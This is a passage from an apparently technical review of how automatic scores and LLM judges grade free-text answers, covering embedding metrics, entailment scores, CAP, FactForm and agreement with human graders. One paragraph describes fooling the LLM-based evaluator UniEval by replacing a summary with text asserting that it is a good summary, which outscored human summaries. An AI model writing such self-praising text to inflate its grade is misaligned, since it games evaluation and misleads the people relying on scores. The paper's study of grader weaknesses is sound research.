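Only C gets the wrong verdict. Adding a second incorrect reference, "Alexander Fleming did not discover penicillin", corrects it, because C scores 0.86 against that reference. However, someone has to foresee the errors. "Howard Florey discovered penicillin in 1928" would pass, since neither incorrect reference has a wrong name. The TruthfulQA pairs also started as near copies of a correct reference, which left them plenty of margin. An answer in a model's own words would start with less margin.

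### Embedding scores under controlled edits

The main experiments on how embedding scores respond to edits date from 2021 to 2023 and used translations and news texts instead of answers. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, set three conditions for a good translation score. Two correct translations should score near 1 against each other, a wrong translation should score below a correct one, and the worse of two wrong translations should score lower.

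The first test used German sentences with two good English translations, one of which served as the reference, and one or two bad ones. BERTScore ranked the other good translation above every bad one for 75.5% of the sentences, and BLEU did so for 36.2%. Guessing would succeed about 38% of the time, since 71% of the sentences had two bad translations. BERTScore was always right on ambiguous words, where an error tends to produce a plainly wrong content word, but it was right only 42.9% of the time on function words. In one function-word example, the reference is "You're crazy, aren't you?", the good translation ends in "right?" and a bad one ends in "or?".

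Their second experiment is the most useful one for grading answers. Each sentence came with a machine translation that contained errors, a human-corrected copy of it, and an independent human translation. With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore scored the corrected copy above the faulty one at least 97% of the time for every type of error. With the corrected copy as the reference, it scored the independent translation above the faulty one between 44% and 50% of the time for six of the seven error types, and 72.7% of the time for the seventh, untranslated words.

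Both set-ups used the same sentences and errors. In the easy one, the right and wrong texts were equally far from the reference in wording, so the error decided the comparison. In the hard one, only the wrong text had the reference's wording. The hard case arises in a benchmark whenever a wrong answer repeats the reference's phrasing, as answer B does.

The third experiment used essays by learners of English that several people had corrected independently. Two people's fully corrected versions of a sentence had an average BERTScore of 0.850. If one error remained in one of the versions, the average was 0.841. The difference in wording lowered the score by 0.150 from the maximum of 1, and the error lowered it by a further 0.009. With two to five errors left in, the further drop was never more than 0.019. Most of these errors are grammatical, so a small drop is reasonable, but a score that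 drops this little for them has little room to penalise worse ones.

Hanna and Bojar conclude that BERTScore ranks sentences with more errors lower, because the average score fell from 0.841 with one remaining error to 0.812 with five. This is weak evidence, because the average score for error-free versions of the same groups of sentences also fell by 0.029. That drop occurred because people's corrections differ more when a sentence needs many of them.

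Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022), in *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, compared news texts with damaged copies. After negation, the average score was 0.65 for NUBIA and 0.77 for BLEURT, both models trained to evaluate text, and between 0.81 and 0.86 for BERTScore, BLEU and the other scores. The researchers had expected a sharp drop and concluded that no score handled negation properly. They are probably right, but they did not test paraphrases, which are needed to judge whether 0.81 is high or low. They also note that their tool may have negated only part of a long news sentence.

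He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, used a more lenient criterion, under which a metric failed only if a damaged text did not score below the original. They tested negation, but it is not among the failures they list. This is compatible with the results of Koch and colleagues, since a fall from 1 to 0.85 would pass.

Even under this criterion, BERTScore F1 failed when He and colleagues cut off the ends of news summaries. Recall fell, as it should, but precision rose enough to cancel the loss. They suspect that different summaries of the same article overlap more at the start than at the end. An answer that stops halfway could benefit in the same way if model answers and reference answers tend to start alike. He and colleagues advise reporting precision and recall next to F1, or giving recall more weight.

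In another edit, He et al. tested UniEval, which asks a language model yes-or-no questions about a summary. They replaced the summaries with a short text declaring that "this" was a coherent, consistent and relevant summary. UniEval gave that text an overall score of 0.905, compared with 0.864 for summaries written by people. The word-overlap score ROUGE-L fell from 0.286 to 0.126. DSPy's SemanticF1 also places the answer inside a language model's prompt. UniEval dates from 2022, so this result doesn't show that current judges have the same weakness, but the edit is easy to try on any of them.

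### Training a score on negated sentences

One remedy is to train the grader on the edits it misses. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, built CANNOT, a dataset of 68,780 sentence pairs. In half of the pairs the second sentence negates or contradicts the first (labelled 0), and in the other half it paraphrases the first (labelled 1). They added human ratings of translations so that the models would still detect other errors, and trained two models. NegBLEURT is a small version of BLEURT, and NegMPNet is an embedding model that scores a pair by cosine similarity.

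They tested both on a set of translations with deliberate errors. The table gives the sensitivity to each edit, which is a weighted difference between the scores before and after the edit.

| Edit | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Name replaced | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
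| Number replaced | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Word misspelled | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Training worked very well on negation and fairly well on opposites, but did little for numbers. In all four columns a misspelled word lowers the score more than a wrong number does, and under NegBLEURT it lowers it three times as much. A grader like this would probably catch answer C but miss B, which is the more worrying case for questions that ask for a date or a quantity.

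The gain also depended heavily on one source of training data, a collection of Wikipedia claims paired with refutations. Without this data, NegBLEURT's sensitivity to negation fell from 0.93 to 0.35. NegMPNet's gain came with a drop in its average result on document-search tasks, from 43.1 to 36.1.

### Entailment in place of similarity

Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, argue that better token matching is a dead end, because similarity is the wrong thing to measure. They use natural language inference instead. For two texts in a given order, an inference model outputs the probabilities of entailment ($e$), contradiction ($c$) and neither ($n$). Two texts that entail each other have the same meaning, so a simple score for answer $a$ and reference $r$ is

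$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(e(r \to a) + e(a \to r)\big).$$

With a flawless inference model, B and C would score 0. A would score 1 if the model resolved "It" correctly. D would score 0.5, because it entails the reference but the reference doesn't entail Fleming's nationality or workplace.

Their test compares a paraphrase with an edited copy of the reference, the hard case in the 2021 experiments. One reference reads "Bilateral trade has increased to more than $100 billion a year." The paraphrase writes the sum out as "one hundred billion dollars", and the wrong copy changes it to $814 billion. Token F1 would be 0.82 for the paraphrase and 0.90 for the wrong copy. Other edits include negations, wrong names and pronouns, missing words, and spelling and grammar errors. The table shows how often each score was higher for the paraphrase, and how strongly it correlated with human ratings of individual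 translations.

| Score | All edits, % | Edits to content only, % | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 34.3 | 28.7 | 0.43 |
| BERTScore | 65.3 | 60.9 | 0.62 |
| BLEURT | 74.8 | 79.8 | 0.71 |
| Entailment, RoBERTa | 85.0 | 92.1 | 0.45 |
| Entailment, DeBERTa | 86.6 | 92.3 | 0.44 |

The entailment scores do far better than the others on the edits but much worse on the human ratings. This may be partly because they were near chance on spelling and grammar errors, which people penalise when rating translations. Grammar usually doesn't matter in a benchmark of factual questions, so this weakness should matter less for free-text answers than for translations.

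The two kinds of score also work well together. When Chen and Eger gave entailment a weight of 0.2 and BERTScore a weight of 0.8, accuracy on the edits rose by about 24% and correlation with ratings rose by about 4%.

They also explain why another team found that similar scores were right more than 95% of the time. That team compared a translation with a damaged copy of the same translation, so the two differed from the reference in the same way except for the error. A claim that a score is "robust to negation" therefore means little unless the reader knows which alternative the negated text was ranked against.

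### Eight classes of answer

These experiments mostly compare a correct text with a wrong one, but models' answers can also be partly correct. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into eight classes and tests whether a score puts the classes in the right order. The table extends one of its examples, a request to name three cities in Europe, using "Paris, Rome, Madrid" as the reference answer.

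| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact | Paris, Rome, Madrid |
| Equivalent | Madrid, Paris and also Rome |
| Alternative correct | Berlin, Vienna, Prague |
| Correct with a true addition | Paris, Rome and Madrid, all of them capitals |
| Partial | Paris and Rome |
| Correct with a false addition | Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo |
| Invalid | Lima, Cairo, Tokyo |
| Contradictory | There are no cities in Europe |

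The first three classes should score equally high, and each later class should score lower than the one before. That gives 25 pairs of classes with a definite order. The researchers acknowledge that this order is a choice, and some users would prefer a partial answer to a padded one.

Their dataset has 8,827 English answers to questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks at school and undergraduate level. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the answers, with a separate instruction for each class. People relabelled 1,638 of them, and their labels agreed well with the intended ones (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

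The researchers also propose a score of their own, context-aware precision (CAP), which has little to do with the precision in F1. A small language model first turns the question and each answer into a statement, so answer A should become a sentence about penicillin. An inference model then compares the answer's statement $a$ with the reference's statement $r$ in both directions. Each direction earns

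$$D = e + 0.3\,n,$$

and the final score is

$$\mathrm{CAP} = 0.85\,D(r \to a) + 0.15\,D(a \to r).$$

The table compares CAP with older scores on the 7,827 test answers. COMET is a model trained to rate translations. The last three columns show how often each score ranked the better answer first.

| Score | Class pairs in the wrong order, of 25 | All answer pairs, % | Equivalent above partial, % | True addition above false addition, % |
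|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 14 | 51.6 | 36.5 | 34.8 |
| ROUGE-L | 12 | 55.4 | 23.2 | 27.7 |
| BERTScore | 11 | 56.2 | 51.9 | 30.9 |
| COMET | 9 | 61.1 | 47.4 | 41.6 |
| CAP | 4 | 77.7 | 59.7 | 69.5 |

BERTScore is little better than guessing at telling a correct rewording from an answer that leaves something out, and much worse than guessing at telling one from an answer that adds something false. A score that doesn't measure truth should be right about 50% of the time on false additions, so the answers containing them probably happened to resemble the references more closely than the correct rewordings did.

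CAP is clearly better, though the comparison favours it. Yotkova and colleagues chose its settings on 1,000 examples from the same dataset but ran the other scores as published, and COMET was made for a different task. They did not test token F1, claim F1 or an LLM judge, so the study doesn't show whether CAP beats the graders that benchmarks would most likely use instead.

CAP's formula would cause mistakes even if the inference model were flawless. The reference entails a partial answer, but the partial answer doesn't entail the reference, so CAP is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.895. For a correct answer with a true addition, the entailment is reversed, so CAP is 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.405. "Alexander Fleming" would score more than twice as high as the full answer D. On the subset that people relabelled, the average CAP was 0.78 for partial answers and 0.50 for answers with true additions.

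Giving the first direction a weight below 0.5 would reverse the order of this pair. But when the researchers tried a weight of 0.3, with no credit for neutral pairs, CAP still put four class pairs in the wrong order, and its correlation with the intended ranking fell from 0.59 to 0.54. They suggest splitting answers into smaller parts and checking each one, which is close to what claim F1 does.

Scores for alternative correct answers are harder to fix. "Berlin, Vienna, Prague" neither entails "Paris, Rome, Madrid" nor contradicts it, so a flawless inference model would return "neither" in both directions, and CAP would be 0.3. A wrong answer that doesn't contradict the reference would get the same score, so one reference isn't enough to tell the two apart reliably. CAP still scores alternative correct answers above invalid ones 73.2% of the time, probably because the inference model encodes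 some facts about the world and because many wrong answers do contradict the reference.

The statements are another source of error. People judged 90.0% of a sample of the training statements to be correct. For questions with several sentences of context, 32.9% of the statements were badly malformed and another 9.6% changed the meaning.

Yotkova and colleagues also collected answers from three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 8B, to 1,000 of the questions, and had people assign the answers to the classes. CAP put four class pairs in the wrong order for GPT-4o, six for Gemini 2.0 Flash and two for Qwen3 8B, about as many as on the constructed answers. These are the figures for GPT-4o, with CAP on a scale of 0 to 100.

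| Class | Answers | Average CAP |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 111 | 97.3 |
| Equivalent | 268 | 78.8 |
| Alternative correct | 235 | 31.6 |
| Correct with a true addition | 213 | 40.3 |
| Partial | 37 | 35.6 |
| Correct with a false addition | 6 | 36.6 |
| Invalid | 123 | 25.7 |
| Contradictory | 6 | 18.2 |

More than half of GPT-4o's correct answers fall into the two classes that CAP scores low, and its alternative correct answers average only six points more than its invalid ones. Most of the editing experiments concentrate on outright contradictions, which are rare in these answers. GPT-4o gave six, Gemini three and Qwen eight. The prompt asked for short exam-style answers, and other tasks may produce more contradictions. On answers like these, handling negation perfectly would change very few grades, while recognising alternative correct answers would change a tenth to a quarter of them.

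## Agreement with human graders

Edited sentences show which errors a score can miss, but not how often those errors occur in models' answers. To measure that, researchers have people grade the same answers and treat their verdicts as the standard, so the results depend on what the graders were asked to decide.

### What the human labels mean

In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) put questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA to five systems and judged by hand whether each answer agreed with the references. Their dataset, EVOUNA, records these judgments. One question asks where the greasers live in *The Outsiders*, and the reference is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". GPT-3.5 answered that they live in a poor part of town called the East Side, while Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot with web search, named both Tulsa and the East Side. EVOUNA labels the first answer incorrect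 and the second correct. The researchers removed questions whose answers change over time, but they kept some references they knew were factually wrong and graded against those too.

The annotators in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues judged whether the answer was true. They saw only the question and an answer, did not know whether the answer was a reference, and could use a search engine. They could therefore accept a correct answer that was missing from the references.

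In other studies, people judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Risch and colleagues collected these judgments for pairs of SQuAD answers that people wrote to the same question. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022), in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, report that 56.7% of these pairs are labelled "completely dissimilar". Most of the pairs share no words, so the figure is not typical of SQuAD, but it shows that a person can answer in good faith and still give an answer unlike the reference. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus also point out that the labels for Natural Questions in the same study are for truth instead of similarity.

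### How to measure agreement

These are the usual measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of answers on which the grader and the person give the same verdict. It depends on how many answers are correct, since a grader that passes everything is right 80% of the time if 80% of the answers are correct.
- **Correlation** with human ratings comes in several versions. Pearson's looks for a straight-line relation, while Spearman's and Kendall's compare only the order.
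- **Kappa**, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.
- **Balanced error** is the average of two numbers: the mean score that wrong answers receive (lenient error) and the mean shortfall from 1 on correct answers (strict error). A grader that gives every answer the same score gets 0.5.
- **AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5.

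### Nine graders against fact-checkers

The most informative comparison so far comes from Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. They drew 998 answers from EVOUNA, half labelled correct and half incorrect, and excluded questions they had used to develop their own grader, FactForm. They locked the scores from nine graders before anyone labelled an answer.

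Two annotators then checked 400 answers against the facts, seeing only the question and the answer. The 400 were all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with an LLM judge and 233 chosen at random from the rest. The researchers weighted the results to represent all 998 answers. The annotators' kappa was 0.74, and a third person settled the 44 disagreements. Excluding refusals and undecidable cases, 272 answers were correct and 112 were incorrect.

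| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Balanced error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 | 0.584 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.368 | 0.806 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 | 0.854 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.241 | 0.850 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.930 |
| LLM judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 | 0.921 |
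| LLM judge, right or wrong | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 | 0.894 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.985 |

Exact match rejected 82% of the correct answers, largely because most of the systems in EVOUNA are chat models that answer in sentences. Shorter answers reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues told two newer models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-8B, to answer concisely. Exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Containment rejected 19 of the correct answers and accepted 2 of the wrong ones.

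Token F1 averaged only 0.33 for correct answers and 0.07 for wrong ones. It can't be used to estimate how many answers are correct, but it scored a correct answer above a wrong one 81% of the time. Wrong answers that nearly copy the reference, like penicillin answers B and C, must be uncommon here, or the lenient error would be much higher. Most of the references are short names, so there is little wording to copy.

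The two trained graders, BEM and PEDANTS, make the opposite mistake and score wrong answers too high. BEM gave wrong answers an average of 0.395. It was trained on short spans that systems had copied from a passage, and Bulian and colleagues had already noticed in a small experiment that it generally accepts answers with more specific details than the reference, whether or not the details are true. Chat models often add such details.

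The three LLM judges saw only the references and had instructions to use nothing else. They rarely accepted wrong answers but withheld 16% to 20% of the credit that correct answers deserved. Feng and colleagues did not test BERTScore or claim F1. DSPy's SemanticF1 is closest to the judge that scores from 0 to 1, and it would probably be just as strict, because its recall depends entirely on the reference.

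### How FactForm uses facts

FactForm adds a source of information that the references lack. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads only the question, writes up to three Wikipedia searches, and condenses what they return into a short factual note. The answer plays no part in the search, so it can't influence which evidence turns up.
2. A language model reads the question, references, note and answer, and fills in a form with fixed options. It records whether the answer commits to one reply, how that reply relates to the references, and whether it makes a false statement about the thing asked. For replies that match no reference, the model also records whether the note supports them. If the note doesn't settle the matter, the model may have to rely on its own knowledge.
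3. Code turns the form into a score. A match with a reference earns 1. Without a match, support from the note earns 1 and contradiction earns 0. If the note is silent, the score is usually in between, such as 0.75 for a different answer that the model believes is correct. A false statement about the thing asked cuts the score to a quarter.

The result makes up 90% of the final score. The other 10% is the model's estimate of the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer, which helps separate answers graded along the same path through the form.

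If the model fills in the form correctly, penicillin answers A and D score about 1, and B and C score about 0. D's additional facts don't lower its score, and would lower it very little even if false, because the form doesn't count errors in details the question doesn't ask about.

FactForm accepted wrong answers about as often as the five-point judge but rejected far fewer correct ones. The note accounts for only part of this advantage. Without it, FactForm's balanced error rose from 0.077 to 0.087, still below the judges' errors, so letting the model use its own knowledge within the form seems to matter more. The ordinary judges' balanced errors fell to between 0.095 and 0.097 when Feng and colleagues gave them the note.

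The lead also depends on the model behind the graders. All the figures above come from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra, the reference-only judges had balanced errors of 0.050 to 0.051 and FactForm had 0.071 on the 285 labelled answers that every LLM grader scored. The intervals for these differences include zero, so neither was clearly better on this measure, although FactForm still had the higher AUROC. FactForm also costs about four times as much, at $0.0034 per answer against $0.0008.

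### Correct answers that the references omit

Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA labels incorrect are factually correct, while about 4% of those it labels correct are wrong. For a question about the largest city in Ohio, the references give Cleveland, which is out of date, so the judge that marks answers right or wrong gave "Columbus" 0. FactForm gave it 1 because the note supported it.

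With these figures, EVOUNA's human labels can be scored as if they were a grader. The weighted sample represents about 642 factually correct answers, of which 144 are labeled incorrect, a strict error of 0.22. Of the 356 wrong answers, 23 are labeled correct, a lenient error of 0.06. The balanced error is 0.14, which is worse than that of the LLM judges. A grader that perfectly predicted whether a person would say an answer agrees with the references would therefore still be well short of perfect at judging factual correctness. The sample overstates how much these errors would distort a typical benchmark score, because half of its answers are ones that EVOUNA labels incorrect, while Wang and colleagues accepted between 65.5% and 90.2% of each system's answers.

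The LLM judges probably do a little better than the labels because they accept some answers that the references don't support. In Feng and colleagues' development data, 26 answers were factually correct but labelled "incorrect". Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, and judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

Better matching of meaning repairs only some of these errors. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted 493 answers that people had accepted and exact match had rejected:

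- In 50.3% of cases, the answer meant the same as a reference.
- In 20.6%, the question had many right answers and the references listed only some. "The United States Postal Service" is a government monopoly, but it was not on the list of examples.
- In 15.0%, the answer and the reference differed in precision, such as "1960" and "July 4, 1960".
- In about 14%, the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong. One reference gave "K'iche'" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, where the correct answer is "Mestizos".

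A perfect semantic F1 would recover the first group and perhaps some of the answers that differ in precision. It should give "Mestizos" a low score, because the word means something different from "K'iche'". BEM reduced the 493 rejections to 217, and a GPT-4-based judge reduced them to 137, but neither did much better than exact match on ambiguous questions and wrong references. *PEDANTS* has a separate rule for correct answers that are missing from the list, and *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment* (2024) argues that a valid answer need not be equivalent to a reference. Accepting such answers reliably requires knowledge beyond the reference.

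### The record from 2019 to 2023

Embedding-based scores did poorly in the first systematic comparison for question answering. In *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019) rated up to 500 answers from each of three benchmarks on a scale of 1 to 5, leaving out exact matches. The table shows each score's Spearman correlation with their ratings. METEOR is a word-matching score that also accepts synonyms and different word endings.

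| Score | NarrativeQA (stories) | SemEval (everyday situations) | ROPES (cause and effect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.75 | 0.64 | not tested |
| ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.57 | not tested |
| Token F1 | not tested | not tested | 0.59 |
| BERTScore | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

BERTScore never had the highest correlation with the human ratings. Giving BERT the passage and the question along with the answer changed the correlations by about 0.01. ROPES questions usually offer two options with similar names. In one case, human raters gave the wrong answer "tip A" the lowest mark, but it gets a token F1 of 0.67 against "tip B" because normalisation deletes the "A" as an article. Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020) followed this work with MOCHA, a set of 40,000 human scores for training better graders.

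Risch and colleagues' cross-encoder, SAS, did much better in 2021, but its lead depended on the measure. The next table shows SQuAD results, with Pearson correlations from Risch and colleagues and Spearman correlations from Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus.

| Score | No shared words, Pearson | No shared words, Spearman | Some shared words, Pearson | Some shared words, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
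| BERTScore, plain BERT | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| BERTScore, network trained on similarity | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SAS | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

SAS leads in both columns for pairs that share words. Semantic scores are meant to handle pairs that share no words, but on these SAS's lead disappears under rank correlation. About 85% of the pairs in Natural Questions share no words, and on these no score in either paper had a Spearman correlation above 0.26. Names and numbers caused many of the errors. SAS gave the pair "11" and "eleven" a score of 0.09 in one order and 0.89 in the other.

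BEM looked close to human quality in 2022. On 5,831 test pairs from SQuAD, it agreed with the human raters 89.7% of the time, while two raters agreed with each other 92% of the time. Token F1 agreed with the raters 76.0% of the time with a pass mark of 0.5 and 82.9% with one tuned on the training data. BERTScore reached about 71% even after tuning. BEM's much weaker result in 2026 is a reason not to trust a trained grader on answers in a style it has not seen.

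EVOUNA showed this effect in 2023. The table gives percent accuracy on Natural Questions. String matching used exact match for FiD and containment for the other systems, and the LLM judge was GPT-3.5.

| System that answered | Answers accepted by people | String match | BERTScore, pass mark 0.5 | LLM judge | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 68.9 | 89.7 | 75.1 | 93.6 | 96.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5 | 84.8 | 69.5 | 84.1 | 96.8 |
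| ChatGPT | 73.0 | 80.3 | 72.8 | 82.2 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4 | 78.8 | 82.5 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 96.6 |
| Bing Chat | 79.9 | 82.3 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 95.5 |

The first column is also the accuracy of a grader that marks every answer correct. BERTScore scored below this baseline for three of the five systems, so its accuracy of around 70% doesn't show that it grades well. On FiD's short answers, the LLM judge agreed with the labels almost as often as a second person did. On Bing Chat's long answers, its agreement was 26 points lower than the second person's and also lower than that of simple containment.

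Kamalloo and colleagues found that early LLM judges were lenient towards long answers. Human graders accepted 71.4% of the answers that InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, gave without examples in its prompt. Exact match accepted 12.6%, BEM 63.5%, and a judge built on InstructGPT itself 77.1%. Of the 86 answers that people rejected, 47 contained claims that no source supported. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of those 47, BEM 18, and a GPT-4 judge 9. The judges of 2026 are strict instead, probably both because the models are better and because their prompts confine them to the references, whereas the 2023 judges were asked only whether the candidate was correct.

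### Long answers and other languages

How much a reference helps in grading long answers depends on how many good answers a question has. For *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of correctness and informativeness for 2,079 answers by seven models. The table shows Spearman correlations with these ratings, averaged over the seven models.

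| Score | ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | ANTIQUE (questions from Yahoo! Answers) | WikiEval (facts from Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 judge, fine-grained prompt | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.46 |

On WikiEval, whose questions have definite answers, ROUGE-L and BERTScore agree with human graders better than the judge does. On ANTIQUE, where people ask for advice and opinions, both scores are almost unrelated to the human ratings. BERTScore follows ROUGE-L closely on all three benchmarks, so embeddings add little to word overlap here. On ASQA, a form of exact match that looks for short reference answers averaged 0.43, well above both ROUGE-L and BERTScore.

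There is less evidence for languages other than English. In German, SAS had a Pearson correlation with human labels of 0.49 for answers without shared words and 0.68 for the others. The correlations for token F1 were 0 and 0.55. In *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering*, Junqueira and Moreira (2026) had native speakers of Portuguese rate four models' answers to 50 questions, mostly about the ocean and climate. The prompt asked for no more than one short sentence. Sabiá-3, a Portuguese-language model, often wrote more, and the raters preferred its answers even though this lowered their word-overlap scores. The paper treats this as a failure of the scores, which is only partly fair because the longer answers broke the instructions. A single rating can't measure both human preference and compliance with the prompt.

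### How far people agree with each other

The human standard has errors of its own, and their size varies with the task.

| Study | What people judged | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, TriviaQA | agreement with the references | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Wang and colleagues, Natural Questions | agreement with the references | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Bulian and colleagues | equivalence to a reference | 0.84 |
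| Feng and colleagues | factual correctness | 0.74 |
| Kamalloo and colleagues, Natural Questions | factual correctness | 0.73 |
| Junqueira and Moreira | four qualities, each from 1 to 5 | 0.13 to 0.50 |

People agree most when they only have to compare an answer with a reference. This consistency makes reference agreement an attractive standard for testing graders, but it comes from ignoring cases where the reference is wrong or incomplete. Part of the difference in agreement also comes from which answers people grade. Feng and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of 0.85 on randomly chosen answers and only 0.50 on answers where the graders had disagreed.

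Kamalloo and colleagues' annotators disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers, mostly because the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date. Written rules help but don't settle every case. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) describes a contestant on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* who answered "endoscope" where the official answer was "laparoscope". The judges ruled the answer wrong during the show and later reversed their decision.

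Disagreement between annotators also limits how finely a study can separate graders. One of Feng and colleagues' annotators marked 113 answers incorrect and the other marked 88. If one annotator settles every dispute, FactForm's balanced error is 0.101 and the right-or-wrong judge's is 0.126. If the other does, the errors are 0.085 and 0.128. FactForm has the lower error either way, but the gaps of 0.004 between the three LLM judges are much smaller than the 0.016 change in FactForm's error, so they don't reliably rank the judges.

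### Whether errors cancel in the average

A benchmark reports an average over many answers, so a grader can misjudge single answers and still be nearly right about a model. The human labels give some support for this. Suppose people accept 80 of 100 answers because they agree with the references. By Feng and colleagues' estimates, about 3 or 4 of those are factually wrong and about 6 of the 20 rejected answers are right, so the true number of correct answers is 82 or 83. The people misjudged nine or ten answers, but the average is off by less than three points.

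Bulian and colleagues found something similar on SQuAD. Human graders scored three systems at 83.3, 96.7 and 96.8, while the systems' token F1 scores were 80.8, 94.2 and 95.0. With one reference per question instead of an average of three, token F1 was 9 to 10 points below the human scores for all three systems.

The arithmetic shows when this works. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that are correct, $\sigma$ the grader's strict error and $\lambda$ its lenient error. The model's average score is

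$$\bar S = p(1-\sigma) + (1-p)\lambda = \lambda + p\,(1-\sigma-\lambda).$$

If the error rates $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every model, the average rises with $p$, so the ranking is right even when the scores are far too low. Differences between models are multiplied by $1-\sigma-\lambda$, which is 1 minus twice the balanced error. With the error rates in Feng and colleagues' comparison, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7.8 points under the right-or-wrong judge and 1.7 points under exact match. A larger benchmark can make up for the smaller gap.

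However, the error rates may not be equal. In Kamalloo and colleagues' data, exact match rejected 22% of the correct answers from DPR, which copies its answers from passages. It rejected 55% of InstructGPT's correct answers when the prompt contained 64 example questions with answers, and 82% when it contained none.

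## Whether the scores rank models correctly

A ranking can survive a bad grader, provided that the grader is about equally bad for every model. For two models, A and B, subtracting one average score from the other gives

$$\bar S_A-\bar S_B=(p_A-p_B)-(p_A\sigma_A-p_B\sigma_B)+\big((1-p_A)\lambda_A-(1-p_B)\lambda_B\big).$$

As before, $p$ is the share of correct answers, $\sigma$ the strict error and $\lambda$ the lenient error. The difference $p_A-p_B$ is the true gap. The terms with $\sigma$ are the credit the grader wrongly withholds, and the terms with $\lambda$ are the credit it wrongly gives. The scores rank the two models correctly unless the net effect of these errors favors the worse model by more than the true gap.

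Suppose a terse model answers 80% of the questions correctly and a wordy one answers 85% correctly. The grader gives both models 5% credit for wrong answers, but for correct answers it gives the terse model 90% credit and the wordy model only 60%.

| Model | Correct answers | Strict error | Lenient error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Wordy | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.52 |

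The better model trails by 21 points. Much smaller errors would also reverse the ranking, since the wordy model falls behind once its strict error passes 0.15. At 0.40, it can't outscore the other model, because it would get only 0.60 even if it answered every question correctly.

Differences of this size do occur. Exact match rejected far more of InstructGPT's correct answers under one prompt than under another, so a model can drop on a leaderboard without getting worse. When two models have similar accuracy, a much smaller difference in strict error can reverse their ranking. If they answer 81% and 80% of questions correctly and the weaker one's strict error is 0.10, the stronger one falls behind once its own strict error exceeds about 0.11.

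### Answer length mistaken for quality

Answer length is a common reason for unequal errors, since a complete answer loses token F1 as it gets longer. Embedding scores can have the same problem. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses questions posted in September 2025 on r/AskReddit, a forum for open questions, and takes every direct reply as a reference, with a median of 14 per question. Five open-weight models with 7 to 10 billion parameters had to answer in under 50 words. The researchers dropped every question that any model refused, which left 11,528. Most of these questions ask for opinions, so a high score means that an answer resembles people's replies, whether or not it is true.

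For the random-pair floor, they compared the replies to each question with the same model's answer to a different question. For BERTScore, they took an answer's highest score over all the replies, and for cosine similarity, they took its average. Scores in the table are out of 100.

| Score | Lowest and highest model | Random-pair floor |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1, raw | 85.3, 86.6 | 84.2 |
| BERTScore F1, rescaled | 19.8, 26.6 | 13.8 |
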